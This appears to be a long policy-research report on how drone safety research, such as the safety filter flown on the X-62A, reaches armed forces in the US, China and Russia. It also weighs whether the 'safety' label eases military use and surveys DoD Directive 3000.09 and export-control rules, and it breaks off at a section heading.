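In September 2024, a pilot at Edwards Air Force Base in California spent five flights trying to push a jet past the limits the filter was meant to enforce. The team set a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum load of 4 g. The filter passed all 14 tests, although the load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the control surfaces respond in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumes. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the jet bounced gently up and down.

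Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. An Air Force grant paid for the research. The work is a clear example of a university method reaching a military aircraft, but it has two important limits. A human was flying, although Guardrails can also supervise an AI pilot. The filter was also given the position of every boundary in advance, so it did not have to detect any. The team lists avoiding other aircraft as future work.

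The changes between the quadrotor and the jet give a fair idea of how much work remains after a paper appears. The team needed a model of how an F-16 moves, a new backup manoeuvre, and a way to translate the pilot's stick movements into quantities the filter uses. It also had to pass commands through Lockheed Martin's software, and it adjusted the filter after asking pilots how the flying felt.

### Companies that grow out of laboratories

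Singletary now runs 3Laws, which he founded with Ames and Thomas Gurriet to sell safety filters. An investor's announcement of $4.1 million in early funding lists industrial arms, boats, racing drones and mobile robots among the machines that 3Laws software can supervise. These uses are mostly civilian, but the company's founders include two of the four people who put the method on a fighter jet, so an armed force that wanted it would know which company to contact. The X-62A paper credits a research grant rather than a purchase from 3Laws, so it is evidence that the method reached the Air Force but not that the Air Force is a customer of the company.

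Gavin Kenneally worked on legged robots at the University of Pennsylvania with US Army funding, then turned the research into a business, Ghost Robotics, in Philadelphia. According to the Reuters report *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), its first customer was the Navy command that oversees the SEALs. The company has since delivered roughly a thousand Vision 60 robots, at $165,000 or more each. Most went to armed forces and government agencies, which use them to watch and search places with harsh conditions.

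Kenneally's case has a funded laboratory, a named inventor, a product and a military buyer, which most drone cases lack. But the technology is a way of building robot legs and is unrelated to collision avoidance.

The shared addresses on the Zhejiang forest-flight paper show a close tie between a laboratory and Differential Robotics, but they do not show who the company's customers are. Unlike Ghost Robotics, Differential Robotics has no documented military orders.

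The Guardian reported in January 2025, based on a statement by a defence industry partner of Faculty AI, that Faculty was developing AI for military drones. The London consultancy had also worked for the British government's AI Safety Institute. In its reply, Faculty described its defence work in terms of safety too, saying that it helps clients build safer and more robust systems. It said it follows the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidance but wouldn't say whether any of the drones could use lethal force, citing confidentiality.

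The institute was set up to study the risks of advanced general-purpose models, a subject far from flight control. The same company had both kinds of client and may have used some of the same staff and skills for each, but the reporting didn't identify any result from the institute's work that was used in a drone.

### What a published design can do

Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs, is the best-documented case of open research crossing a border. Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army funded a robotics alliance that included the University of Pennsylvania, MIT and the maker of the Abrams tank. In 2016 the Pennsylvania group removed the heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the robot's legs, so it could sense the ground better. In 2019 an MIT laboratory presented Mini Cheetah, a small robot that built on this work and could do backflips.

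Ben Katz, who helped develop Mini Cheetah, described its actuators, the motor units that move the legs, in a master's thesis. Within six months he found Chinese copies for sale online. He told Martina that the dimensions of the popular Go series, made by the Chinese company Unitree, matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". In his own master's thesis in 2016, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, cited MIT's earlier work and Kenneally's Army-funded paper, and named defence among several possible uses.

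Unitree says it developed its motors, controllers and some of its sensors independently. The two accounts are partly compatible. Joao Ramos, who worked at the MIT laboratory at the same time as Katz, says Unitree copied the robot's shape and structure but credits the company with the "proper engineering" that made mass production possible. Martina found nothing underhanded in this, because the US researchers had published their findings to advance the field.

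It is less certain how far the design then reached the Chinese armed forces. State television has shown Go2 robots alongside troops, and a modified robot from another Unitree series firing a rifle. Footage of an exercise is good evidence that soldiers tried the robots, but it does not show that the armed forces bought them. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, found records of Unitree sales to universities that have supplied equipment to military units. Unitree says its products are for civilian use, and in 2022 it signed a pledge not to weaponise robots.

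The design also returned to the United States. In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver to buy two Go2s, on the grounds that no US company made enough robots of satisfactory quality, though Reuters couldn't establish whether the Army bought them. Later that month US Marines fitted a rocket launcher to a Go1.

A safety filter would be easier to copy than a robot leg in one way, because it consists of a few equations and needs no factory. Any competent control engineer could program the Zhejiang filter from the published formulas. A copy would also be much harder to trace. Katz could recognise his robot by its measurements, but two teams that independently program the same barrier condition will produce much the same behaviour, and photographs of a drone don't show its software.

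### Chinese contracts and patents

China's military publishes notices of some of its purchases, and these give the broadest view of who supplies it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a sample by hand.

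In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries with their parent organisations. Of the 15 leading suppliers, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, which advertises the 96-drone swarm, was among the three state-owned companies with the most contracts. The Seven Sons of National Defence and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also ranked high.

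Nearly three-quarters of the 338 contract winners were firms that reported no state ownership. Together, these firms won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did, and averaged about three each. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. Some universities without well-documented defence ties also won contracts for products with clear military uses.

Established arms makers and their partner universities are still the Chinese military's leading suppliers, so a civilian drone laboratory is not its most likely source. But a small company founded by researchers can evidently sell to it, and most of the newer suppliers are not under US sanctions.

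The study's data don't show how many of the contracts were for drones, because "AI-related" covers products as varied as language models, virtual reality, logistics and smart factories. The data also omit classified purchases and some of the notices from early 2023. The sums are small, too. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. McFaul and colleagues point out that a public contract can lead to follow-on work that the military awards by invitation or without competition, which would not appear in their data. Some firms that report no state ownership almost certainly have indirect ties to the state.

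Contract notices list the buyer and seller but seldom the research behind the product. Patents are more helpful for identifying that research. In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. Two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help.

One of the patent filings came from Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons. It describes using DeepSeek, a Chinese company's general-purpose AI model, to improve the decisions of a drone swarm facing "low, slow, small" threats, a military term for drones and light aircraft. The filing documents a military-linked university adapting a civilian product for what looks like air defence, which is very different from crash prevention. A large language model might help decide which drone should chase which intruder, but it is poorly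 suited to correcting a drone's course a hundred times a second.

Reuters couldn't establish whether all of the products it read about had been built, and it warned that a patent doesn't necessarily describe working technology. An applicant can file one long before having a working product, or without ever building one. In the same review, Reuters found a November 2024 tender for packs of robot dogs to scout for threats and clear explosives, but it couldn't determine whether the order had been filled.

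Trade fairs are another source, though a weaker one. Hosford found a Chinese patent cited in the sales literature for a radar-absorbing drone coating, and takes this as a sign of a significant link between a research institution and military applications. The citation shows where the seller says the coating came from. Hosford also thinks that civilian companies' claims about swarms make the state-owned company's 96-drone claim more credible. This is less convincing, because both sets of claims come from sellers.

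### Russian drawings and wind tunnels

Russia has passed some drone technology to China more directly. Maggard (2026) of C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates security threats, based *A Marriage of Convenience* on trade records, company filings, leaked documents and academic papers. Its drone cases involve Norinco, China's state-owned maker of army weapons.

SPLAV, Russia's main maker of rocket artillery, sent Norinco technical documents for a "reconnaissance rocket" in 2014 and 2015, and apparently again in April 2022. The rocket probably releases a small drone in mid-flight. In March 2025 China unveiled the Feilong 60A, an attack drone that launches from a Norinco rocket launcher and can reportedly work in swarms. Three months later Norinco tested a drone fired from a cannon. As Yurchenko (2026) reports in *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones*, C4ADS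 believes the Russian documents sped up work on both drones, but acknowledges that it bases this mainly on how similar the systems look.

The shipments are strong evidence that designs changed hands. The resemblance is weaker evidence that Norinco used them, since any drone launched from a tube will probably be slim, with folding wings. A drawing, a part number or an engineer's testimony would settle whether it did.

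Russia's state aerodynamics institute also provided wind-tunnel testing as a service to Norinco. It tested model aircraft at least nine times between 2022 and 2024 and returned them with the data. Such data can save a designer months of trial and error, but it doesn't affect how a drone avoids trees.

Russian and Chinese university researchers wrote 86 papers together on drones and other unmanned systems between 2022 and 2026, about 17 a year, up from about three a year between 2009 and 2021. Drone research has grown in many countries, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

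Evgeny Neretin, who heads a department at the Moscow Aviation Institute, has written several papers with researchers tied to Chinese defence laboratories, which also helped pay for the papers. According to Yurchenko, the early papers concern autonomous drone combat, and more recent ones concern keeping several drones in formation while they track targets. Formation flight is partly a safety problem, because the drones must not hit one another. Unlike most cases of co-authorship, these papers have an explicit military purpose and an explicit military funder, but no drone is known to use their algorithms.

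In June 2025 the Chinese government approved a joint institute between the Moscow Aviation Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons. Maggard expects such contacts to matter most in the long term, as students and staff get to know each other. But Maggard also finds that Beijing has limited its weapons cooperation with Moscow when that cooperation didn't serve China's technological ambitions.

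### A researcher accused of hiding military work

People can carry knowledge that no paper contains, so this route is important but very hard to document. A criminal case from 2026 shows how easy it is to overstate. Terrill (2026) reports in *Former University of Michigan researcher accused of hiding Chinese military drone ties* that US authorities charged a Chinese national with making false statements. They allege that he ran a company that makes drones for the Chinese armed forces, but denied any involvement in military products when customs officers questioned him in 2023.

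He came to the University of Michigan in 2012 on a visa to research aeroelastic wings, which are long and flexible and bend in flight. That research concerns wing structure, not collision avoidance or machine learning. He is accused of lying to officials, not of stealing or exporting research, and as of May 2026 he had not been arraigned. A finding that he lied would not establish that anything he learned in Michigan went into a Chinese drone.

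### How strong each case is

A case below is "proven" only if it meets the standard for a transfer set out at the beginning. It is "plausible" if there is evidence for part of the path, and "shared method" if common ideas are all that is known.

| Case | Strongest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, from Caltech to the X-62A | The inventors' own flight-test report | Proven, on a test aircraft with a human pilot |
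| Legged robots, from Pennsylvania to the US Navy | The inventor's company and its military customers | Proven, but not drone research |
| Mini Cheetah to Unitree, then to the Chinese military | Matching dimensions and a thesis for the first step; television footage for the second | First step close to proven; second plausible |
| SPLAV's rocket-launched drone to Norinco | Shipping records and a resemblance | Plausible |
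| DeepSeek in Beihang's swarm | A patent filing | Plausible |
| Neretin's formation-flight algorithms | Joint papers with defence-laboratory funding | Shared method |
| The Zhejiang filter | The same mathematics in military-related work | Shared method |
| Faculty AI | One company with both kinds of client | Shared expertise; no named result |

In the two proven cases, the people who invented the method also took it to the military. The evidence is so good partly because they had every reason to publicise their success. A foreign engineer who quietly programmed a published filter into a strike drone would leave almost no evidence, so the table may reflect which transfers are visible more than which are common.

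The CSET study and the Michigan case have no grade because neither includes a research result to trace. Auto GCAS has no grade because it was already in military service when Hobbs and colleagues presented it as a model for autonomous aircraft. Here, a fighter jet system influenced the control engineers who now write about safe robots.

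## Whether calling it safety research eases military use

The inventors of Guardrails called it a safety filter, and the Air Force flew it on a fighter jet. The name may have helped. Or the Air Force may simply have wanted software that keeps a jet within its limits, whatever its name. People who suspect that the word "safety" eases military use may mean any of four things:

1. Researchers who would refuse to work on weapons agree to work on safety.
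2. Reviewers, ethics boards and export officers look less closely at a safety project.
3. Safety projects attract money that the same work would not get under another name.
4. Armed forces put drones into service sooner, because a lack of evidence that the drones were safe had been holding them back.

The claims about recruitment, scrutiny and money depend on how people describe the research, but the claim about fielding depends mostly on what the research achieves, because a filter can prevent crashes whether or not people call it safety research.

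### "Basic research" as moral shelter

Widder and colleagues make the fullest case that a reassuring label draws scientists into military work, although they studied the label "basic research", not "safety research", in 7,187 Pentagon funding documents. They argue that the label gives scientists "moral wiggle room", because many who wouldn't build a weapon see basic research as morally separate from war and so can take the Pentagon's money for it. But they say the work is still connected to war, and that scientists start to frame their problems as the Pentagon does to improve their chances of a grant.

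One of their examples comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where computer scientists debating the ethics of military funding distinguished weapons research from other research. The university's robotics engineers had developed an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher, which counted as non-weapons research because the university had not built any weapons onto it. Work on a drone that avoids trees would also count as non-weapons research by that standard.

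They also criticize the "one small problem" pattern, in which a funding call praises a method and then asks for help with a flaw. They object that the flaw always becomes a reason to spend more and never a reason to stop. A 2020 call acknowledged that tiny disturbances can easily defeat deep learning, but still presented machine learning as a way to improve effectiveness, citing the success of self-driving cars that were then only in trials.

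This objection is weaker than it seems, because engineers in every field find flaws and ask for money to fix them. The practice is suspicious only if funders ignore evidence that the fix has failed. The Pentagon refused to consider deep learning in several earlier funding calls, which suggests that it sometimes did count a method's flaws against it.

Widder and colleagues come closest to discussing the safety label when they examine "human-machine teaming", a phrase the Pentagon uses for people and AI working together. They argue that the phrase reassures the public that humans will stay in control of attacks, and so helps to justify automating more of them. Calling a drone project "safe" could have the same effect. But the researchers didn't interview any scientists about why they took military funding, and they say they aren't mainly trying to attribute intentions to anyone.

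### "Safety revisionism"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, worry about safety claims that have too little evidence. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy engineers measure a risk and the public, through its institutions, decides how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then have to produce a safety case, a document that uses evidence to show that a particular machine stays below the limit in a particular setting.

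According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies have adopted safety terms without the methods behind them. The companies describe general tests of a model as safety evaluations, although the tests have no stated use and no agreed limit on harm. An official who has to approve a military system may see familiar terms and think the system meets familiar standards, when it has only "a veneer of safety". Khlaaf and West call this substitution "safety revisionism" and say it allows armed forces to adopt AI faster by lowering the standard that the AI has to meet.

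Most of Khlaaf and West's evidence concerns military decision software and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, not flight control. But a drone paper can still mislead an official in the way they fear. Their example is safety integrity levels, which engineers use to rate protective systems. A system at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it has to act, while one at the highest may fail no more than 0.01% of the time.

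The Zhejiang drone, whose filter works on a "provably safe set", failed in 25% of simulated runs at 7 metres per second, too often for even the lowest level. At 5 metres per second it had no failures in 400 runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, so this result supports the second-lowest level at best. The comparison is loose, because a filter may act many times in one run and not every failed run is a crash. But an official who read only the words "provably safe" would think the drone much safer than these results suggest.

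Khlaaf and West do not object to making weapons reliable. They want the military to keep its established testing, which they say aims to prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the law. In a separate statement, the AI Now Institute supports a moratorium on military AI "until and unless sufficient assurances can be established". Under that rule, successful safety research would end the moratorium. This would probably not reassure Widder and colleagues, who want scientists to face up to their part in American military power.

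### The case for making military drones safer

Military machines kill people by accident, and the people who work on them can prevent some of those deaths. A drone that carries explosives and drifts off course may come down on a house or on the unit that launched it, and a filter that keeps it on course protects both.

Defenders of military robotics also expect fewer deaths in attacks that go as planned. In 2015 DARPA gave a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania $5.5 million to develop autonomous flying robots. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist there who had worked at the Pentagon, said in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Dept. of Defense grant for drone-like research raises ethical questions* that more reliable and precise technology could make the armed forces more effective and reduce civilian casualties. Claire Finkelstein, a law professor, pointed out that a machine can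 take a soldier's place in danger, but said it must be safe and people must keep "meaningful human control". A safety filter doesn't answer her other question, which was who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed the wrong person: the designer, the programmer or the person who sent it.

Predictable flight is also necessary, though far from sufficient, for a drone's lawful use in an attack. The law of war requires attackers to aim at military targets and take precautions to spare civilians. A commander cannot do either with a drone that flies unpredictably whenever it meets an obstacle.

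Defenders also argue that if careful researchers stay away, armed forces will build the same weapons with less care. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that Russia has come closest to a fully autonomous strike drone with its V2U and does not face the West's ethical or regulatory limits. It concludes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

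This argument is hard to reconcile with DARPA's reason for funding safety research, which was that armed forces couldn't make full use of machines they didn't trust. If an army would use a certain drone anyway, safety research makes the drone less dangerous and does little to speed up its deployment. If the army would wait for evidence of safety, the research leads it to deploy the drone. Each may be true of different weapons, but anyone making the argument has to say which kind the research is for.

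Even when a filter makes each flight safer, total harm also depends on the number of flights. If a filter cut accidental deaths from four to two per thousand flights, and commanders responded by flying 3,000 flights instead of 1,000, deaths would rise from four to six. The extra flights might replace artillery fire that would have killed more people, or they might be attacks that nobody would otherwise have made. Nobody has published figures that would settle this for drones with safety filters.

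### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The defenders' most concrete argument is that testing requirements give officials a formal reason to stop a bad weapon. The Pentagon's main rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. In March 2026, a Congressional Research Service primer (2026) still listed the 2023 version as the latest update.

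The directive is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful, especially those that lead to an "unintended engagement". The earlier version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines this as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. Possible causes include jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. This is engineering safety applied to a weapon, so deliberate harm to the chosen target does not count as a failure.

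Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Developers must test such weapons under realistic conditions, and most need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the official account *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) adds that commanders and operators must follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and their rules of engagement.

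A filter that steers a drone around trees does not select targets, so adding one to a strike drone whose pilot chooses the target would not, by itself, make the drone an autonomous weapon or require the senior review. If the drone chooses its own targets, reviewers would see the filter's test results as part of the evidence. The directive therefore gives developers a reason to want safety research, mainly for drones that choose their own targets, which are the weapons that worry critics most.

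Opinions differ on whether the duties restrain anyone. The 2023 revision is 24 pages, up from 15, and adds ethical principles, a decision flowchart and a working group to oversee the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits and made the path clearer for developers. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked whether any autonomous weapons had been approved, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review, so outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

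### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it annually. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 duties are the latest known. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) quotes the memorandum's aim to "responsibly accelerate" military AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes an argument in Washington over whether the government adequately limits the use of AI in bombing.

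NSPM-11 also requires military AI to be controllable, which CSIS explains as people being able to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Runtime assurance is a narrow, automatic form of such monitoring and correction. The new policy could therefore increase demand for the methods that drone safety laboratories develop, even as it pushes the Pentagon to move faster.

Both the Senate Armed Services Committee and the Pentagon are pressing for speed. In June the committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgment and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently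 unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

An armed force can get a weapon into service by producing the evidence its rules require or by changing the rules to require less. Safety research helps only with the first. If the rewritten directive relaxes the testing requirements, weapons will enter service faster, and safety research will contribute less to that. Khlaaf and West's warning about weakened standards would then apply to drones even if no one had misused the word "safety".

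### Combat research without the label

Some researchers in China publish military drone research without safety wording, which suggests that such wording is not what makes the work acceptable there. In May 2026, a team from Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, and Xidian University published a study in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, one of China's leading aeronautics journals. *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2026) covers drone swarms that search for targets and attack them in a setting described as highly adversarial.

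Their method is for swarms whose radio links keep breaking. Each drone builds a graph that links it to nearby drones, targets and search areas. A neural network extracts useful patterns from the graph, and a memory unit fills in when the drone loses sight of something. When drones can communicate, the software selects the most important messages. A tactical layer then assigns drones to targets and decides how much to commit to each, and a lower layer carries out the commands. In simulation, the swarm completed 37.14% more of its tasks than one that followed fixed rules. With radio range severely limited, it still succeeded 94% of the time.

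The trade site DroneXL reported a "100% kill rate", a figure that is not in the paper's abstract. It rightly warned that a perfect score in simulation reflects the simulator as much as the drones, and that the paper describes an algorithm, not a weapon in service.

Two months later, researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical and Yan'an University published *Hierarchical Graph-Attention Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It covers a similar problem but describes it in terms of civilian uses and safe separation.

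| | Strike paper, May 2026 | Safe-separation paper, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Finding and attacking targets in several areas | Inspection, emergency response, environmental monitoring, search and rescue |
| Upper layer | Assigns targets and resources | Allocates resources |
| Lower layer | Carries out commands | Controls each drone |
| Changing teams | Graph-based neural network | Graph-based neural network |
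| Poor communications | Yes | Yes |
| Collision avoidance in the abstract | Not mentioned | Blocks some actions and rewards safe spacing |
| Success in simulation | 94% with very short radio range | 82.6% to 92.9% in three scenarios |

The success rates aren't comparable, because the tasks differ. There is no evidence that the same people did both studies, and graph-based networks are common in swarm research. The similarity shows only that one family of methods can serve both purposes. The safety wording in the July paper describes a real function, since a shield blocks unsafe actions.

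The strike paper did not need that wording to find a publisher or a funder. It acknowledges a natural science foundation grant and a fund run by a national key laboratory for airborne sensing. The same is true of *A multi-UAV cooperative air combat decision-making method* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to plan air combat between groups of drones. It appeared in the same journal and credits the civilian National Natural Science Foundation of China.

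In the West, papers on "agile flight" and drone racing, such as those on the Delft racing drone, advertise speed and report abilities that an armed force could use just as well. Lockheed Martin and Anduril both sponsored racing contests, which suggests that fast flight attracts arms makers even when no one mentions safety. The Zhejiang filter made a drone faster at a given success rate, so the same gain can be described as "safe" or "agile".

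These cases are evidence that military research doesn't need the safety label, but the label may still help in some places. A researcher at a university with decades of defence work has little reason to disguise a combat study, but one at a German university with a civil clause, which commits it to peaceful research, has much more reason to choose mild words. China's open combat papers are almost no evidence of how researchers under a civil clause would behave.

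### Verdicts on the four claims

| Claim | Verdict | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label recruits researchers who would refuse weapons work | Plausible | Weak and indirect |
| The label lowers scrutiny | Possible in keyword searches, otherwise unproven | Very weak |
| The label brings in money | True of some safety programmes, doubtful for the word alone | Moderate |
| Safety research speeds fielding | True for crewed and costly aircraft, less clear for cheap drones | Fairly strong |

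The argument that the safety label helps recruit researchers to military work rests on an analogy with the label "basic research". When the University of Pennsylvania accepted DARPA funding, Horowitz described its military grants as being for "really basic science", and the student newspaper called the laboratory's work purely academic. The same article said that the grant called for robots able to find and choose targets on their own. If that description was accurate, the word "basic" made the work sound much less military than it was. But nobody in the article defended the work as safety research. Mario Sznaier, who led the Navy-funded project at Northeastern, said he valued the award for its steady funding and shared interests. A survey asking researchers which projects they had turned down, and why, would be better evidence than these examples.

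The available evidence mostly shows reviewers using criteria other than the safety label. Pennsylvania's research office told The Daily Pennsylvanian that military grants follow the same principles as other federal grants, and that researchers may publish freely. Carnegie Mellon's default rule also concerns freedom to publish, so papers on safe flight and fast flight would both pass. The House committee's investigators selected papers by funder and partner, so calling a paper "safe" would not have kept it off their list.

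A keyword search like the one by MERICS, which used terms such as "target tracking", would probably find the Northwestern Polytechnical strike paper but could easily miss the one about safe separation. The British campaigners who rated 65 research programmes also gave weight to a project's stated purpose. Mild wording could lower a rating under such a system, but there is no known case of it changing a reviewer's decision.

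DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme both funded research specifically on safety. The latter required applicants to address safety directly, so an otherwise identical project that ignored it could not have won funding. Applicants had to use the word "safety", but the programme rewarded the content of their research. Other calls show that military funding doesn't depend on the word. In a 2019 call quoted by Widder and colleagues, DARPA sought technology that would give the armed forces "increased lethality". The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys unmanned systems, had a budget request of about $54 billion for fiscal 2027, far more than any drone safety programme.

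The word "safety" can also put funders off. Khlaaf and West quote a 2025 speech in which US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Soon afterwards, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A drone researcher who wants Pentagon money today might do better to use "assured", "reliable" or "trusted". If researchers change their wording to suit the politics, a search for "safety" will miss much of the relevant work.

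The evidence on fielding is better because it comes from the people who decide. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to use autonomy more aggressively. A 2022 DARPA call responding to a later board report described trust as key to adopting autonomy. Air Force engineers presented runtime assurance as a way to get autonomous controllers certified, and the X-62A team could not have let machine-learned pilots fly a jet with people aboard without some such protection. In these cases, a lack of assurance was an obstacle to fielding that safety research helped to reduce.

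Armies require less proof of safety for cheap strike drones. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. An army that expects to lose most of its drones has little reason to wait for a proof that each one will avoid every collision. It may still want the filter because more drones will reach their targets, but in that case the filter improves performance and does not make approval easier.

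### The missing study

Nobody has compared what happens to drone papers with and without safety wording. A useful study would take several years of papers on drone flight through clutter and compare those with "safe", "safety" or "shield" in the title or abstract to those that describe the work as agile flight, obstacle avoidance or high-speed navigation. Researchers would match each paper in the first group with one in the second by year, country, type of institution, method, top speed and whether the drone flew outdoors.

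They would then compare three outcomes. For funding, they could record who paid and whether the money was a grant or a contract. For review, they could ask universities how long each project took to pass and what questions the ethics and export offices raised. For military use, they could count later citations in arms makers' patents and by authors at defence-linked institutions, identified from a published list. A citation is weak evidence of use, but the same weakness would affect both groups.

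The study would have to be large. If 10% of papers without safety wording and 15% of papers with it later gained a military citation, the researchers would need about 690 papers in each group, or somewhat fewer with good matching, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There might not be enough papers on drones with safety filters, so the researchers might have to include ground robots.

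Matching papers cannot fully separate the effect of the word "safety" from the effect of the research it describes. A paper on barrier functions is likely to mention safety because barrier functions are meant to keep systems safe. If such papers drew more military citations, the reason might be that armed forces want the mathematics, regardless of the safety label.

An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could write two versions of a project summary, differing only in whether they say "safe navigation" or "agile navigation", and send each reviewer one version at random. If 30% of reviewers would refer the agile version for further checks and 20% the safe one, about 290 reviewers per version would be enough to detect the difference. The same design would work with programme officers deciding what to fund, or with doctoral students deciding which project to join. These experiments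 would directly test the wording's effect on scrutiny, funding and recruitment, but not on fielding. To study fielding, researchers would need the Pentagon's records of which weapons its reviewers delayed or rejected, and why.

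## What export controls and research security rules cover

An export officer reviewing a drone paper needs to know what the technology does, whether it is public, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Calling the paper "safe" makes no difference under export law.

Export controls restrict what may leave a country, regardless of who funded it, and violating them can be a crime. Research security rules, which are mostly conditions on public funding, restrict whom funded researchers may work with. A US professor with no Pentagon grant can write a paper with a colleague at Beihang University without breaking a funding rule, but may commit a crime by mailing that colleague a drone. A professor with a Pentagon grant can lose it for writing the same paper, even if nothing in the paper is export-controlled.

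### Which drones need a licence

About 40 states, including the United States, Russia and nearly all EU countries, belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods for export control. Each member then writes the lists into its own law.

The main drone entry, 9A012 in both US and EU law, covers civilian drones that can fly under control beyond their operator's natural sight. The drone must also be able to stay up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if it can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h. Obstacle avoidance isn't a criterion, so the entry covers a simple survey plane that flies for 90 minutes but not a quadrotor that flies for 12 minutes, however well the quadrotor avoids trees.

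The lists also cover the technology needed to develop or produce such a drone, but only the part responsible for reaching the threshold. For an endurance limit, that part is more likely to concern the wing or the engine than the safety filter. The lists separately cover software specially designed to operate a listed drone, so the same filter could become a controlled item if an engineer adapted it for a drone that flies for an hour.

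Another set of entries is closer to safety research. The lists define an "active flight control system" as one that prevents unwanted motion by processing the output of several sensors and automatically issuing corrective commands. This definition nearly describes a safety filter, but the entries on technology and source code cover only some of these systems, such as those that reconfigure themselves after a fault. They might therefore cover a filter that keeps a damaged drone in the air, but usually not one for avoiding branches.

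China is not a Wassenaar member, though its endurance limits for drones are similar. Under its Export Control Law of 2020, technical data can be a controlled item, and supplying such an item to a foreigner can count as an export. In September 2023 China began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radars and radio links, and temporarily for some consumer drones. A year later it ended the temporary control but banned the export of any civilian drone that the exporter knows is for military use.

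None of these rules restricts what a laboratory in Hangzhou gives to the Chinese armed forces, or what one in California gives to the US Air Force, because nothing leaves the country.

### What US law leaves free

The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items. Two exclusions take most university research out of them altogether.

One exclusion from export controls covers published information, meaning technology or software that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Material released through journals, libraries, open conferences or public websites qualifies. So does a manuscript sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided its authors intend to make it public if a journal accepts it.

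Export control regulations also exclude fundamental research, which they define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Applied work qualifies on the same terms as theory. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent, but not if the sponsor can veto publication.

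The exclusion covers a project's results but not all of its inputs. If a manufacturer lends a laboratory the confidential manual for a controlled autopilot, the manual is still subject to export controls.

These protections date from the Cold War. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, warns that recent US government actions may point to a narrower approach when a project or collaborator poses a higher security risk.

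Military items come under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department enforces. These rules also exempt public information and some university research, but more narrowly. They can restrict detailed technical data about the F-16 that carried the Guardrails filter, even though the filter's general mathematics is public.

### Deemed exports

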